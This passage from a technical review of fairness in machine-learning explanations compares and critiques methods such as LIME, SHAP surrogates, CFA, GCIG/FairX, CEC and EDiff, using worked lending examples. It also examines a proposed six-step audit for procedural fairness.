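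A simpler change is to adjust how widely LIME spreads its artificial people. Balagopalan and colleagues varied the spread from 0.001 to 20 and found small gaps at both extremes. At the widest spread, fidelity was close to 100% for every group, probably because almost all the artificial people were so far away that the surrogate fitted little except the model's prediction for the person being explained. Such a surrogate can have high fidelity even though its coefficients reveal almost nothing about how the model treats similar people.

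### Balanced samples for tree surrogates

Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the training data for the global tree surrogates by duplicating random members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not significantly reduce the gaps across the datasets. The results looked promising for the neural network on MIMIC, but the AUROC gap widened substantially for the logistic regression on the same dataset.

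Giving a smaller group more weight makes most sense if the tree's explanations are worst for that group. In the original audit, they were worst for the largest group in two of the eight combinations of dataset and black box, so balancing could help little there. In the other six, including the logistic regression on MIMIC, they were worst for a smaller group, so something else must explain the wider gap on MIMIC. Duplicating patients adds no new information about the model's behaviour, and a small tree may fit the repeated cases too closely.

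Chance may also have contributed. The logistic regression predicted death for about 4% of MIMIC patients, or about 85 people in the test set. With so few, the standard error of the AUROC difference between the sexes is roughly 5 points. Comparing two trees on the same patients cancels only some of this noise.

### Equal quality or the best for the worst-served group

A repair can aim to make explanations equally good for every group, or to make them as good as possible for the worst-served group. Suppose one surrogate is 95% accurate for men and 85% for women, and another is 80% accurate for both. Choosing the second would make explanations worse for everybody. Balagopalan and colleagues expect a similar trade-off between fidelity gaps and overall fidelity, and suggest that maximising fidelity for the worst-served group may be more appropriate in such cases. They add that some rare groups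 may be harder to approximate.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, studied this choice for ordinary predictions. If ε<sub>k</sub>(h) is the error of model h on group k, they look for

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\; \max_k\; \varepsilon_k(h)$$

Any model with equal errors across groups is also a candidate for h*, so the highest group error under h* cannot exceed that model's common error. No group therefore has a higher error under h* than under an equal-error model. To find h*, the algorithm trains a model, increases the weight of each group according to its error and trains again. After many rounds, it makes each prediction with a model picked at random from all the rounds.

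On COMPAS, the team compared this approach with an algorithm that equalises errors, using the same type of classifier for both and considering race and sex together. Minimising the worst group's error brought it to about 0.325, with other groups' errors as low as 0.295. Equalising errors gave every group an error of about 0.38 to 0.39, so even the worst-served group's error was about 6 percentage points lower without equalising. On Seoul bicycle-hire data, where the groups were seasons, equalising raised the errors for autumn and winter without helping spring or summer.

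These results concern errors in predicting outcomes, measured on the training data for COMPAS, so they apply to explanations only by analogy. The algorithm could train a global surrogate if it were given the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes, but Diana and colleagues did not test that. They also offer a version that minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error below a set maximum. For explanations, this would mean choosing the surrogate with the highest overall fidelity among those with at least, say, 90% fidelity in each group.

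The trade-off is probably worse for global surrogates than for LIME. A small tree has only a few splits, so a split that helps with one group may take the place of one that would help with another. LIME fits a separate surrogate to each person, so improving the explanations for women doesn't have to worsen those for men unless both depend on a shared setting such as λ. Equal explanation quality may still matter if applicants compete for a fixed number of places, because better explanations for one group could put the other at a disadvantage.

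### Other surrogates, averages and separate calibration

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's linear surrogate to improve fidelity where the model's decision boundary is curved. In the simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, LIME's largest gap arose because a straight line could not follow two different rules. A more flexible surrogate might narrow gaps of that kind, but it could also be harder for an applicant to read. Flexibility alone is not enough, since the trees in the 2022 audit could represent non-linear rules and still had gaps.

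Stability is another target. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2020 study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME explanations had lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. The study attributed this to more variable estimates for groups with little training data. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard average the two methods' scores, citing a result that an average can be more stable than either method alone:

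$$E_{\text{agg}}(f,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E_{\text{SHAP}}(f,x) + E_{\text{LIME}}(f,x)\bigr)$$

Averaging helps most when the two methods' errors cancel. If a small change in a person's data moves SHAP's scores by 0.02 and LIME's by 0.20, the average moves by between 0.09 and 0.11, which is more than SHAP's scores move alone. Averaging can therefore introduce a gap from LIME that SHAP does not have. This may be why the average showed a difference between groups on recidivism data when SHAP did not. The average is also hard to interpret, because it corresponds to neither method's comparison. For example, the bank applicant's scores for debt are −0.15 from SHAP and −0.28 from LIME, which average to −0.215.

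Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often the predicted outcome occurs. According to the *Mondrian (Conditional) Calibration Playbook* for the Python package calibrated-explanations, users can calibrate separately for each protected group to get group-specific estimates of uncertainty. Löfström and Löfström (2024) presented the approach behind this option in *Conditional Calibrated Explanations*. It leaves the black box unchanged, but the explanations describe the calibrated probabilities instead of the model's original output, so better calibration does not necessarily make them more faithful to the original model.

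Separate calibration can also widen gaps when groups are small. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tested it on prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes meant to include the true one 90% of the time. Across 12 groups defined by race and education, separate calibration raised coverage for some groups below the target, but also for groups already above it, so the overall gap widened. The smallest groups had too few cases for reliable adjustments. A version that restrained the adjustments cut the largest increase in the average size of a group's prediction sets from 0.442 to 0.159 outcomes. This test did not cover explanations, but any repair that estimates separate settings for each group faces the same shortage of data.

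## Training models to give matching attributions across groups

A repaired explanation method can describe a biased model more evenly, but the model stays biased. Several teams have therefore added a term about explanations to the model's own training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises differences between the groups' explanations, and λ sets the balance between them. Most of these methods improved the measure they trained on, but there is less evidence that the models' decisions became fairer. One model had a perfect fairness score on German Credit, probably because it approved every applicant.

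### Equal explanation quality

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, introduced the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm, or CFA, which tries to give both groups explanations of equal quality. They rank everyone by the quality of their explanation, label the top K% as high quality (q = 1) and calculate two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{REF}} = \bigl|P(q=1 \mid s=0) - P(q=1 \mid s=1)\bigr|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{VEF}} = \bigl|\bar Q_0 - \bar Q_1\bigr|$$

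The ratio-based gap, REF, compares the share of each group whose explanations rank in the top K% by quality. The value-based gap, VEF, compares the average quality Q̄ of each group's explanations within that top K%. Suppose a bank has ten male and ten female applicants, and the four best explanations belong to two men, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two women, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The ratio-based gap is zero, because a fifth of each group is in the top four. The value-based gap is 0.85 − 0.45, or 0.40.

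The experiments used a cruder quality score. The researchers hid the explanation's top-ranked feature and checked whether a correct prediction became wrong. Each person scores 1, 0 or −1, so there are many ties.

CFA does not train on these gaps directly. A neural network turns each person's features into a list of internal numbers, called a hidden representation, and bases its prediction on that list. CFA makes the two groups' representations similar, once with all features present (H) and once with the top-ranked features hidden (H<sup>m</sup>):

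$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = D(H_0, H_1) + D(H^m_0, H^m_1)$$

Here D is a distance between the groups. If the representations match both before and after hiding the features, the predictions should change by similar amounts in both groups. Reducing the first distance is a common way to equalise outcomes, so CFA also trains for fair outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues tested CFA on German Credit, a recidivism dataset and two sets of Portuguese pupils' grades. Compared with an ordinary network, it reduced seven of eight outcome gaps. On German Credit, the demographic parity gap fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points. But CFA reduced only four of the eight explanation gaps, and it never had the smallest explanation gap of the four methods compared. On German Credit, the ratio-based explanation gap grew from 4.5 to 10.0 points and the value-based gap from 8.9 to 12.9.

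CFA had the best overall score on every dataset. The score adds up predictive performance and subtracts the gaps between groups in outcomes and explanations. On German Credit, it rose by 28.6 points. Smaller outcome gaps raised it by 29.7 and better predictions by 3.6, while larger explanation gaps lowered it by 4.8.

Wang and colleagues object that CFA compares the quality of explanations, not the decision process. Suppose a bank counts debt twice as heavily for women as for men, and the explanations report this accurately to everyone. The explanations are equal in quality, although the bank reasons differently about the two groups. Zhao and colleagues had considered comparing the attributions themselves but decided against it because explanations vary for many reasons, and it takes expert knowledge to say which differences are unfair.

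### Penalising differences between matched people

Wang and colleagues made that comparison in the follow-up study described earlier, which trained networks to give similar people similar attributions. The procedural score GPF<sub>FAE</sub> could not serve as the penalty, because it has no usable gradient and SHAP is too slow to run at every training step. Wang and colleagues used plain gradients instead. They matched each of the k people in the training data with the most similar person in the other group and penalised the average difference between their lists of gradients, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>:

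$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPF}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl\lVert e_1^{(i)} - e_2^{(i)} \bigr\rVert_1$$

This penalty is zero for a linear model, even one that gives weight to sex, because the model applies the same weights to both groups and so has the same gradients for everyone.

### One person, two baselines

In March 2026, Popoola and Sheppard proposed Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. It needs no matched pairs, because it explains each person twice, from two different baselines:

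1. Average the features of everyone in group g with true outcome y. With two groups and two outcomes, this gives four baselines, b<sub>y,g</sub>.
2. For each person, calculate integrated gradients from both groups' baselines for that person's outcome. An applicant who repaid is compared with the average man who repaid and the average woman who repaid.
3. Divide each list of attributions by its length, so that only the proportions count.
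4. Penalise the distance V between the two lists.

$$V(x;y) = \left\lVert \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})\rVert} \right\rVert_2$$

The full training method, FairX, adds a penalty on outcomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{ig}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCIG}} + \lambda_{\text{fair}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

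L<sub>GCIG</sub> is the average of V, and L<sub>fair</sub> penalises an outcome gap, such as a violation of equalised odds. The software takes 8 to 16 steps along the line from each baseline, which slows training by about the same factor.

### Identical weights can still incur a penalty

A linear model shows what the two baselines measure. If feature j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, its integrated gradient is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so the difference before step 3 is

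$$w_j(x_j - b_{y,0,j}) - w_j(x_j - b_{y,1,j}) = w_j\,(b_{y,1,j} - b_{y,0,j})$$

The person's own value x<sub>j</sub> cancels out, leaving each weight times the gap between the group means, which is the same for everyone with the same outcome.

The bank's model introduced at the start never receives sex as an input. In this example, our applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 35 and 10 years in the job, and would repay. Men and women who repay have the averages below.

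| Feature | Weight | Men's average | Women's average | Attribution from men's baseline | Attribution from women's baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.008 | 55 | 45 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Debt | −0.010 | 20 | 20 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Years in job | 0.020 | 6 | 4 | +0.08 | +0.12 | −0.04 |

After step 3, the distance between the two lists is 0.44. (The paper's pseudocode divides by the sum of the absolute scores instead, which gives 0.27.) The model is penalized even though it applies the same three weights to everyone. Training can reduce this penalty by moving weight from income and years in job to debt, and a model that used only debt would have no penalty.

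For linear models, then, GCIG measures reliance on features whose averages differ between groups. The differences in the table add up to −0.12, so women who repay score 0.12 lower on average than men who repay. A bank may have good reason to reduce this gap, but it is a difference in outcomes for people of equal merit and doesn't show that the model weighs features differently for women and men.

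The measure can also miss a bias completely. Suppose that, among both people who repay and people who default, every man works 40 hours a week, while half the women work 20 and half work 60. A model that approves only people who work 35 to 45 hours approves all the men and none of the women. Both groups average 40 hours, so the baselines are the same and the penalty is zero.

Popoola and Sheppard found a weak correlation of 0.24 between GCIG and the equalised odds gap across 140 trained models, and they conclude that explanations capture a separate dimension of fairness. The correlation may be weak partly because step 3 discards the size of the attributions, and so the size of any shortfall.

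### FairX against six other methods

The comparison included an ordinary network and five methods for reducing outcome gaps. One method alters the features before training, three constrain the model during training, and one sets a separate decision threshold for each group afterwards. The equalised odds gap here is the sum of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Lower values are better on every measure.

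| Dataset | GCIG, ordinary network | GCIG, best of the six | GCIG, FairX | Equalised odds gap, ordinary network | Equalised odds gap, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.152 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

FairX predicted about as well as the ordinary network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds, was within 0.01 of the ordinary network's on every dataset.

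FairX was bound to do well on GCIG because it was the only method trained on it. The size of its improvement is also uncertain, because the network with no fairness terms scored very differently in two experiments. It scored 0.193 in the main comparison (lower is better), but 0.030 in a separate experiment on COMPAS, in which Popoola and Sheppard removed parts of the loss one at a time. The second score is better than FairX's in the main comparison. In the separate experiment, adding the explanation penalty alone lowered the score by only 6%, to 0.028, and the full loss lowered it to 0.023.

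The COMPAS models also had F1 scores of 0.967, which is implausibly high for predicting who will reoffend. One of the inputs probably reveals whether the person reoffended.

### Matched applicants with a shared baseline

In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard, in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, studied credit decisions with a different measure, counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC). It compares each applicant x with a real applicant x̃ from the other group who has the same true outcome and the most similar finances. Experts choose the financial features, leaving out those that stand in for race or sex, such as postcode. Both explanations start from the same baseline b, the average for the first applicant's group and outcome:

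$$\Delta_{\text{CEC}} = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b)}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b)\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x;b)}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x;b)\rVert} \right\rVert_2$$

The score runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for opposite ones.

The shared baseline avoids a problem caused by GCIG's separate group baselines. Popoola and Sheppard compare an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars in a group that averages 50,000 with one who earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000. If each income is measured from its own group's average, the attributions are in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model weighs income identically for both applicants. With a shared baseline of 50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects the actual incomes. They prove that, when gradients are roughly constant, separate baselines add a "spurious term" equal to the gradient times the gap between the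 group averages. GCIG compares two explanations of the same person, so for a linear model this term accounts for the entire difference between them.

Dividing by length can also exaggerate tiny differences between attributions. Suppose the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and 5 years in the job, and two matched applicants differ from it only in income, with one earning 51 and the other 49. The bank's model gives their incomes attributions of +0.008 and −0.008. Scaled to equal length, these become +1 and −1, so the pair gets the worst possible score of 1. Incomes of 50.01 and 49.99 would also score 1. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches can raise the score of a fair model, but their claim that the quality of the match limits the effect does not hold near the baseline.

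"Hidden bias" here means that a pair gets the same decision but different reasoning. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained to reduce the prediction error, the equalised odds gap and CEC together. HMDA is a set of US mortgage records from 2024.

| Dataset | CEC, ordinary | CEC, trained | Hidden bias, ordinary | Hidden bias, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
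| Adult | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| HMDA | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

The synthetic data offer a rough test for false alarms because their outcomes depend only on financial features unrelated to group membership. The ordinary network predicted these outcomes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992), so there is little reason to expect it to treat the groups differently, yet the measure put 39% of people in the hidden-bias category. Differences between the matched applicants probably account for much of this, and they may also inflate the figures for the real datasets.

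On German Credit, the researchers also trained a network with only the prediction and CEC terms. Its equalised odds gap fell from 0.26 to exactly zero, which they took as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes fair outcomes. A simpler explanation is that the network approved everyone. Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference* (2025), list the ratio of the two outcomes in German Credit as 2.33, so about 70% of borrowers are good risks. Approving all of them gives no gap and an F1 score of

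$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235$$

The network's F1 score was 0.8235. Popoola and Sheppard themselves report that strong CEC penalties pushed the model towards near-constant predictions.

### Changing only the protected attribute

Germino and colleagues designed EDiff, the measure mentioned earlier that changes only a person's recorded sex or race and compares the explanations. If φ<sub>j</sub> is the SHAP score of feature j and A the protected attribute, then

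$$\text{EDiff} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j \bigl|\phi_j(x_i \mid A=0) - \phi_j(x_i \mid A=1)\bigr|$$

For a linear model, changing the recorded sex alters only the attribution for sex, so EDiff is the size of the weight on sex. If a bank's linear model takes 0.20 off every woman's score, its EDiff is 0.20, however much men and women differ in income or debt.

This comparison assumes that the effect of sex on a decision is only the change that results from altering the recorded sex while everything else stays fixed. EDiff therefore misses bias that passes through features such as occupation, and its altered records may describe people who could not exist.

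Matching real applicants avoids comparisons with impossible people but still requires assumptions. Popoola and Sheppard say their matches are not causal counterfactuals. Matching on the true outcome also assumes that the records show who deserved the loan, but lenders only learn whether the people they approved repaid.

EDiff's training loss adds three equally weighted terms: one for the F1 score, one for the demographic parity gap and one for EDiff. Calculating SHAP scores at every step would take too long, so a second network, FastSHAP, trained alongside the main one, estimates them. Using small samples of people early in training and larger ones later cut the average processing time by another 66%.

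The researchers compared nine methods on nine datasets, with ten random splits of each. The table gives average ranks for three of the methods, where 1 is best.

| Training loss | F1 | Demographic parity | EDiff | GPF<sub>FAE</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| EDiff only | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 6.53 |
| All three terms | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.02 |

Training on EDiff alone produced the worst average rank for F1 of all nine methods. The combined loss balanced F1, demographic parity and EDiff better. Across all possible weightings of the three measures, the faster version of the new method came out best for 59%, and the next best method for 17%. This comparison favours the new method because none of its rivals had trained on EDiff.

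Two law school models show what EDiff adds to outcome measures. Both had demographic parity gaps below 0.3 points, but one had an EDiff of 0.43 and the other 0.03. In the model with the higher EDiff, a penalty for being male offset an advantage that men had on other features. The two models were chosen as the best and worst examples from one trial.

### A better score with the same bias

A common objection to all these methods is that matching attributions does not guarantee unbiased decisions. Let D(f) be any measure of attribution differences in a model f, and B(f) any measure of bias in its decisions. Training on D makes D small, but some models with a small D have a large B, because D depends only on the attributions for particular people, pairs or baselines, and these do not determine every decision the model makes. Training can produce such a model without anyone intending it. If the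 historical decisions in the training data were biased, a biased model may well predict them better than other models with equally small D, in which case the prediction term will favour it.

Suppose the bank that takes 0.20 off women's scores trains a new model to reduce EDiff. The new model ignores sex but takes 0.20 off part-time workers' scores. If 60% of women and 10% of men work part-time, women lose 0.12 on average and men lose 0.02. EDiff has fallen from 0.20 to zero, but the gap between women and men is still 0.10, half of what it was. GCIG would detect the use of part-time work, because the average for part-time work differs between the groups, but it would miss the rule about working 35 to 45 hours.

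In FairX's results on the Adult dataset, the GCIG score fell by 72% but the equalised odds gap barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.141, even though the loss penalised both.

The 2020 technique by Dimanov and colleagues, described earlier, also produced models of this kind. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard list as one of the field's limits that fair explanations do not make a model fair. An auditor therefore learns little from a good score if the company trained its model to do well on the same measure.

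### Checks outside the training penalty

The most useful evidence comes from measures that the explanation penalty did not target directly.

| Method | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFA | The two explanation quality gaps | Smaller than the ordinary network's in 4 of 8 cases |
| Gradients of matched people | Demographic parity gap | Smaller on average, larger on COMPAS |
| FairX | No second measure of the decision process | – |
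| CEC | Demographic parity gap | Smaller on all four datasets |
| EDiff alone | GPF<sub>FAE</sub> | Worse rank than the ordinary network |
| EDiff with F1 and demographic parity | GPF<sub>FAE</sub> | Slightly better rank than the ordinary network |

The CEC result is less independent than it looks, because that method also trained on the equalised odds gap, which is closely related to demographic parity. Wang and colleagues also trained on gradients but evaluated their networks with SHAP, which guards against improvements that appear in only one kind of attribution. Germino and colleagues measured EDiff with a new FastSHAP network fitted after training. This rules out that the model had only exploited errors in the first network, but the measure and the type of explainer are still the same as those used in training.

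The clearest warning is that training on EDiff made GPF<sub>FAE</sub> worse and led to a poor rank on it, even though both are meant to measure whether a model reasons alike about similar people. Ranks do not show how large the change was, and training on EDiff alone does not teach a network to predict anything well.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence from hate-speech detection. They measured bias by replacing the words for one group with those for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the prediction changed, which requires no attributions. The better explanation methods gave group words higher attribution scores in texts where the prediction changed more, and they still identified biased predictions after training had reduced the models' reliance on those words. Penalising the group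 words' attribution scores during training also helped to reduce bias.

But the scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. This matters for every method here, because a developer who tunes λ by looking at attributions is making that choice. The outcome measures also gave conflicting results. Training the language model BERT on texts with the racial group words swapped reduced the average change in its predictions from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but increased the racial disparity in false negatives from 10.0 to 18.5.

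Other researchers have reversed the experiment by training models for fair outcomes and then examining their attributions. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025), trained an image model to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. They selected the photographs so that wearing a necktie correlated with smiling, and treated the necktie as the protected attribute. The model trained without debiasing gave considerable weight to the pixels around the tie.

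Fine-tuning the model for fair outcomes moved some of that weight elsewhere. Methods that remove the concept of a necktie from the model's internal representations moved more of it. They also reduced the equalised odds gap without training on any fairness measure, but lowered accuracy. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that changing a model's fairness affects its attributions, and vice versa. However, a necktie occupies one area of a photograph, whereas the effects of sex or race on a loan application may be spread over many features.

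Changing only the decision threshold did not change the image model's attributions, because the threshold applies after the model produces its score. Popoola and Sheppard's two studies of tabular data nevertheless report large changes for a method that sets a separate threshold for each group. On Adult, the method raised GCIG from 0.191 to 0.248 and CEC from 0.478 to 0.602. Popoola and Sheppard interpret the rise in CEC as harm from equalising outcomes. But new thresholds cannot change the attributions of an unchanged network, so the rise must come from a different underlying network or from how they calculated attributions for the adjusted decisions.

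## How the tests differ and what a single evaluation would need

The tests described so far measure different things, and each can miss faults that another would detect. In the table, "ground truth" means the standard used to judge whether an answer is right or wrong.

| Test | Question | Quantity compared | Ground truth | Unit of analysis | Faults it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAUD-Detect (Shamsabadi and colleagues) | Does a surrogate hide the model's bias? | Rates of wrong approval and wrong refusal | The model's decisions | One surrogate | A misleading ranking of features |
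| AXE (Rawal and colleagues) | Do the top-ranked features predict the decision? | Accuracy of predictions from similar people | The model's decisions about real people | One person | A ranking that names a correlated feature the model ignores |
| Fidelity gap (Balagopalan and colleagues) | Does a surrogate imitate the model equally well for every group? | Fidelity | The model's predictions | Group average | Equally common errors in opposite directions |
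| Five quality measures (Dai and colleagues) | Are attributions equally good for both groups? | Agreement with weights, prediction gap, stability, consistency, complexity | Known weights for one measure, the model's response to noise for another | Group average in each data split | Small but consistent differences |
| Tests on text (Dhaini and colleagues) | Are explanations of language models equally good for men and women? | Seven measures, including the effect of removing top-ranked words | The model's confidence in the altered text | One text | Whether the model or the method causes a gap |
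| Simulations (Mhasawade and colleagues) | What causes LIME's gaps? | Fidelity | The model's decisions | Group average | A misleading ranking of features |
| Quality gaps (Zhao and colleagues) | Does each group get its share of good explanations? | Effect of hiding the top-ranked feature | The true outcome | One person | Unequal reasoning that the explanations report accurately |
| GPF<sub>FAE</sub> (Wang and colleagues) | Does the model reason alike about similar people? | Attributions of matched people | None | A set of 100 pairs | Bias through a feature that matched people share |
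| EDiff (Germino and colleagues) | Does recorded sex or race change the explanation? | One person's attributions before and after the change | None | One person | Bias through other features |
| GCIG | Does the explanation depend on which group supplies the baseline? | One person's attributions from two baselines | None | One person | Bias when the groups' averages are equal |

The three measures of procedural bias at the bottom of the table have no ground truth and assume that the attributions are accurate, so a faulty explanation method can create a difference or hide one. Tests that do have a ground truth can still be too coarse. Rawal and colleagues point out that several popular metrics check only the order and signs of a linear model's weights. Those metrics favour the same explanation whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3, although the relative importance of the two features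 differs.

### Passing one test does not imply passing another

Consider three invented lending models:

- The district model uses debt and takes points off everyone from a district where most residents belong to a minority.
- The hours model approves only people who work 35 to 45 hours a week. Every man works 40 hours, half the women work 20 and the other half 60.
- The offsetting model takes points off men, which exactly cancels the advantage that their higher incomes give them.

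| Model | Approval rates | EDiff | GCIG | GPF<sub>FAE</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Hours | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Offsetting | Missed | Found | Found | Found |

No two tests give the same results across the three models. EDiff misses the district and hours models because neither uses the protected attribute as an input. GPF<sub>FAE</sub> misses the district model because it compares neighbours who get the same penalty, but it flags the hours model because no woman works close to 40 hours. The offsetting model passes only the comparison of approval rates, though whether offsetting is a fault is a moral question. SHAP with all its features would have no fidelity gap on any of the three models.

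Failing a test does not prove a fault either. The bank's original model had a GCIG distance of 0.44, even though it applies the same three weights to everyone and does not use sex as an input.

### One condition for all the measures

In their May 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard propose a single condition that they believe all these measures approximate. Let E(X) be the explanation a person receives, A the protected attribute and X<sub>rel</sub> the features relevant to the task. Explanations are fair if, for every set S of possible explanations, every combination r of relevant features and every two groups a and b,

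$$P\bigl(E(X) \in S \mid X_{\text{rel}}=r,\ A=a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \in S \mid X_{\text{rel}}=r,\ A=b\bigr)$$

The condition requires that people who are alike in all relevant features receive the same mix of explanations, whatever their group. Suppose a bank treats applicants' income, debt and years in their job as relevant, but not their postcode, and its model penalises one postcode. Among applicants with identical finances, 30% of the women and 10% of the men live there. The penalty then appears in 30% of the women's explanations and 10% of the men's, so the condition fails.

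Popoola and Sheppard also list five axioms for a fair explanation system:

| Axiom | Requirement | Existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people from different groups get similar explanations | GPF<sub>FAE</sub> |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only the protected attribute barely changes the explanation | EDiff |
| Distributional parity | The groups' explanations as a whole have similar distributions | Value-based quality gap, equalised explainability |
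| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs each group the same on average | Differences in recourse cost |
| Epistemic accessibility | Members of every group can understand, contest and act on explanations | None |

Equalised explainability, proposed in 2024, requires the two groups' lists of attributions to have the same distribution. Recourse cost is the effort a refused person must make to get a different decision.

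The axioms do not all follow from the condition. Popoola and Sheppard call counterfactual stability the formal statement of the condition, but if postcode is irrelevant, the district model satisfies that axiom and still violates the condition. Distributional parity requires more than the condition does. If women owe more on average, a model that uses only debt will give women and men different explanations overall, even though it treats people with the same debt alike.

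Under strict distributional parity, two groups have the same distribution of explanations. SHAP scores determine the prediction, so with SHAP the groups also have the same distribution of predictions and no demographic parity gap. By the same argument, the condition itself requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in the relevant features.

The survey rates how completely each existing measure captures the condition:

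| Measure | How it allows for other differences between people | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio-based and value-based quality gaps | It does not | Partial |
| Equalised explainability | It does not | Moderate |
| GPF<sub>FAE</sub> | Matches similar people | Moderate |
| GESD (stability) | Alters each person's data slightly | Moderate |
| EDiff | Keeps all other features fixed | Strong |
| GCIG | Keeps the person and the true outcome fixed | Strong |
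| MESD (stability in intersecting groups) | Separates people by true outcome and adjusts for small groups | Strong |
| Recourse cost | Considers only changes people can make | Domain-specific |

The "strong" ratings are hard to justify. EDiff misses bias that operates through postcode. GCIG compares two explanations of one person, whereas the condition compares explanations of different people. MESD measures how much explanations change when the data change slightly, but explanations for two groups can be equally stable and still give entirely different reasons.

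### The six-step audit

Popoola and Sheppard turn the framework into an audit with six steps:

1. Compare outcomes between groups, using measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity.
2. Compare explanations between groups, using GPF<sub>FAE</sub> together with the value-based quality gap or GESD.
3. Calculate EDiff by changing each person's protected attribute.
4. Compare the cost of recourse between groups.
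5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later data or a different population, and calculate a measure of change over time called TEF(t).
6. Ask people from the affected groups whether they can identify the main reason for a decision, know how to contest it and consider it fair.

Starting with outcomes is sensible, and the recourse and human steps cover harms that an auditor cannot detect from attribution scores. But an auditor could not carry out step 5 as written, because the survey never defines TEF(t). Step 3 also treats any EDiff above zero as a sign of unfairness, although errors in estimating SHAP scores would put it slightly above zero for most models.

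The audit may also never test whether the explanations are accurate, because an auditor who chooses GESD in step 2 learns only whether they are stable. No step checks for fairwashing either. The survey's table of failures lists "Anders impossibility" where it should give a metric for fairwashing, but this is a theoretical result that an auditor can't calculate.

### Who decides which features are relevant

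The choice of relevant features can determine the result. If a bank declares every input relevant and its model never receives sex, applicants with the same relevant features have identical inputs and get identical explanations, so the bank passes no matter how harmful its use of postcode is. If the bank declares postcode irrelevant, the same model can fail.

Popoola and Sheppard define the relevant features as everything except the protected attribute and its proxies, and they list postcode, occupation and credit history as examples of proxies. This rule would exclude credit history, which is one of the best grounds for a loan decision. Many financial features both predict repayment and correlate with race or sex, and the definition gives no way to classify them.

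Other researchers have given this choice to experts or members of the public. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, leave it open but provide information that could help. They use Shapley values to divide both the model's accuracy and its demographic parity gap among the features. On the Adult dataset, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but it also contributed heavily to the gap between the sexes. In an audit, someone other than the company should decide, before seeing the results, whether using such a feature is acceptable.

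### Equal explanations can be equally wrong

The condition does not require explanations to be accurate. A method that gives every applicant the explanation "your debt was too high" satisfies it for any model. If the model refuses men because of their debts and women because of their sex, accurate explanations violate the condition, while the debt explanation satisfies it despite being false for women. Without a separate test of accuracy, an evaluation using the condition would therefore favor fairwashing.

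The condition does not cover quality gaps either. In the same example, everyone receives the same explanation, but it is right for all the men and wrong for all the women. Popoola and Sheppard treat explanation quality as a simplified version of the explanation, but quality also depends on the model, so the same list of scores can be accurate for one person and inaccurate for another. An evaluation therefore needs to measure accuracy and similarity separately.

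### Can explanations certify a fair process?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that explanation methods with only black-box access are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They base this on the proposition above that, under any such method, a fair model and an unfair one can have identical explanations.

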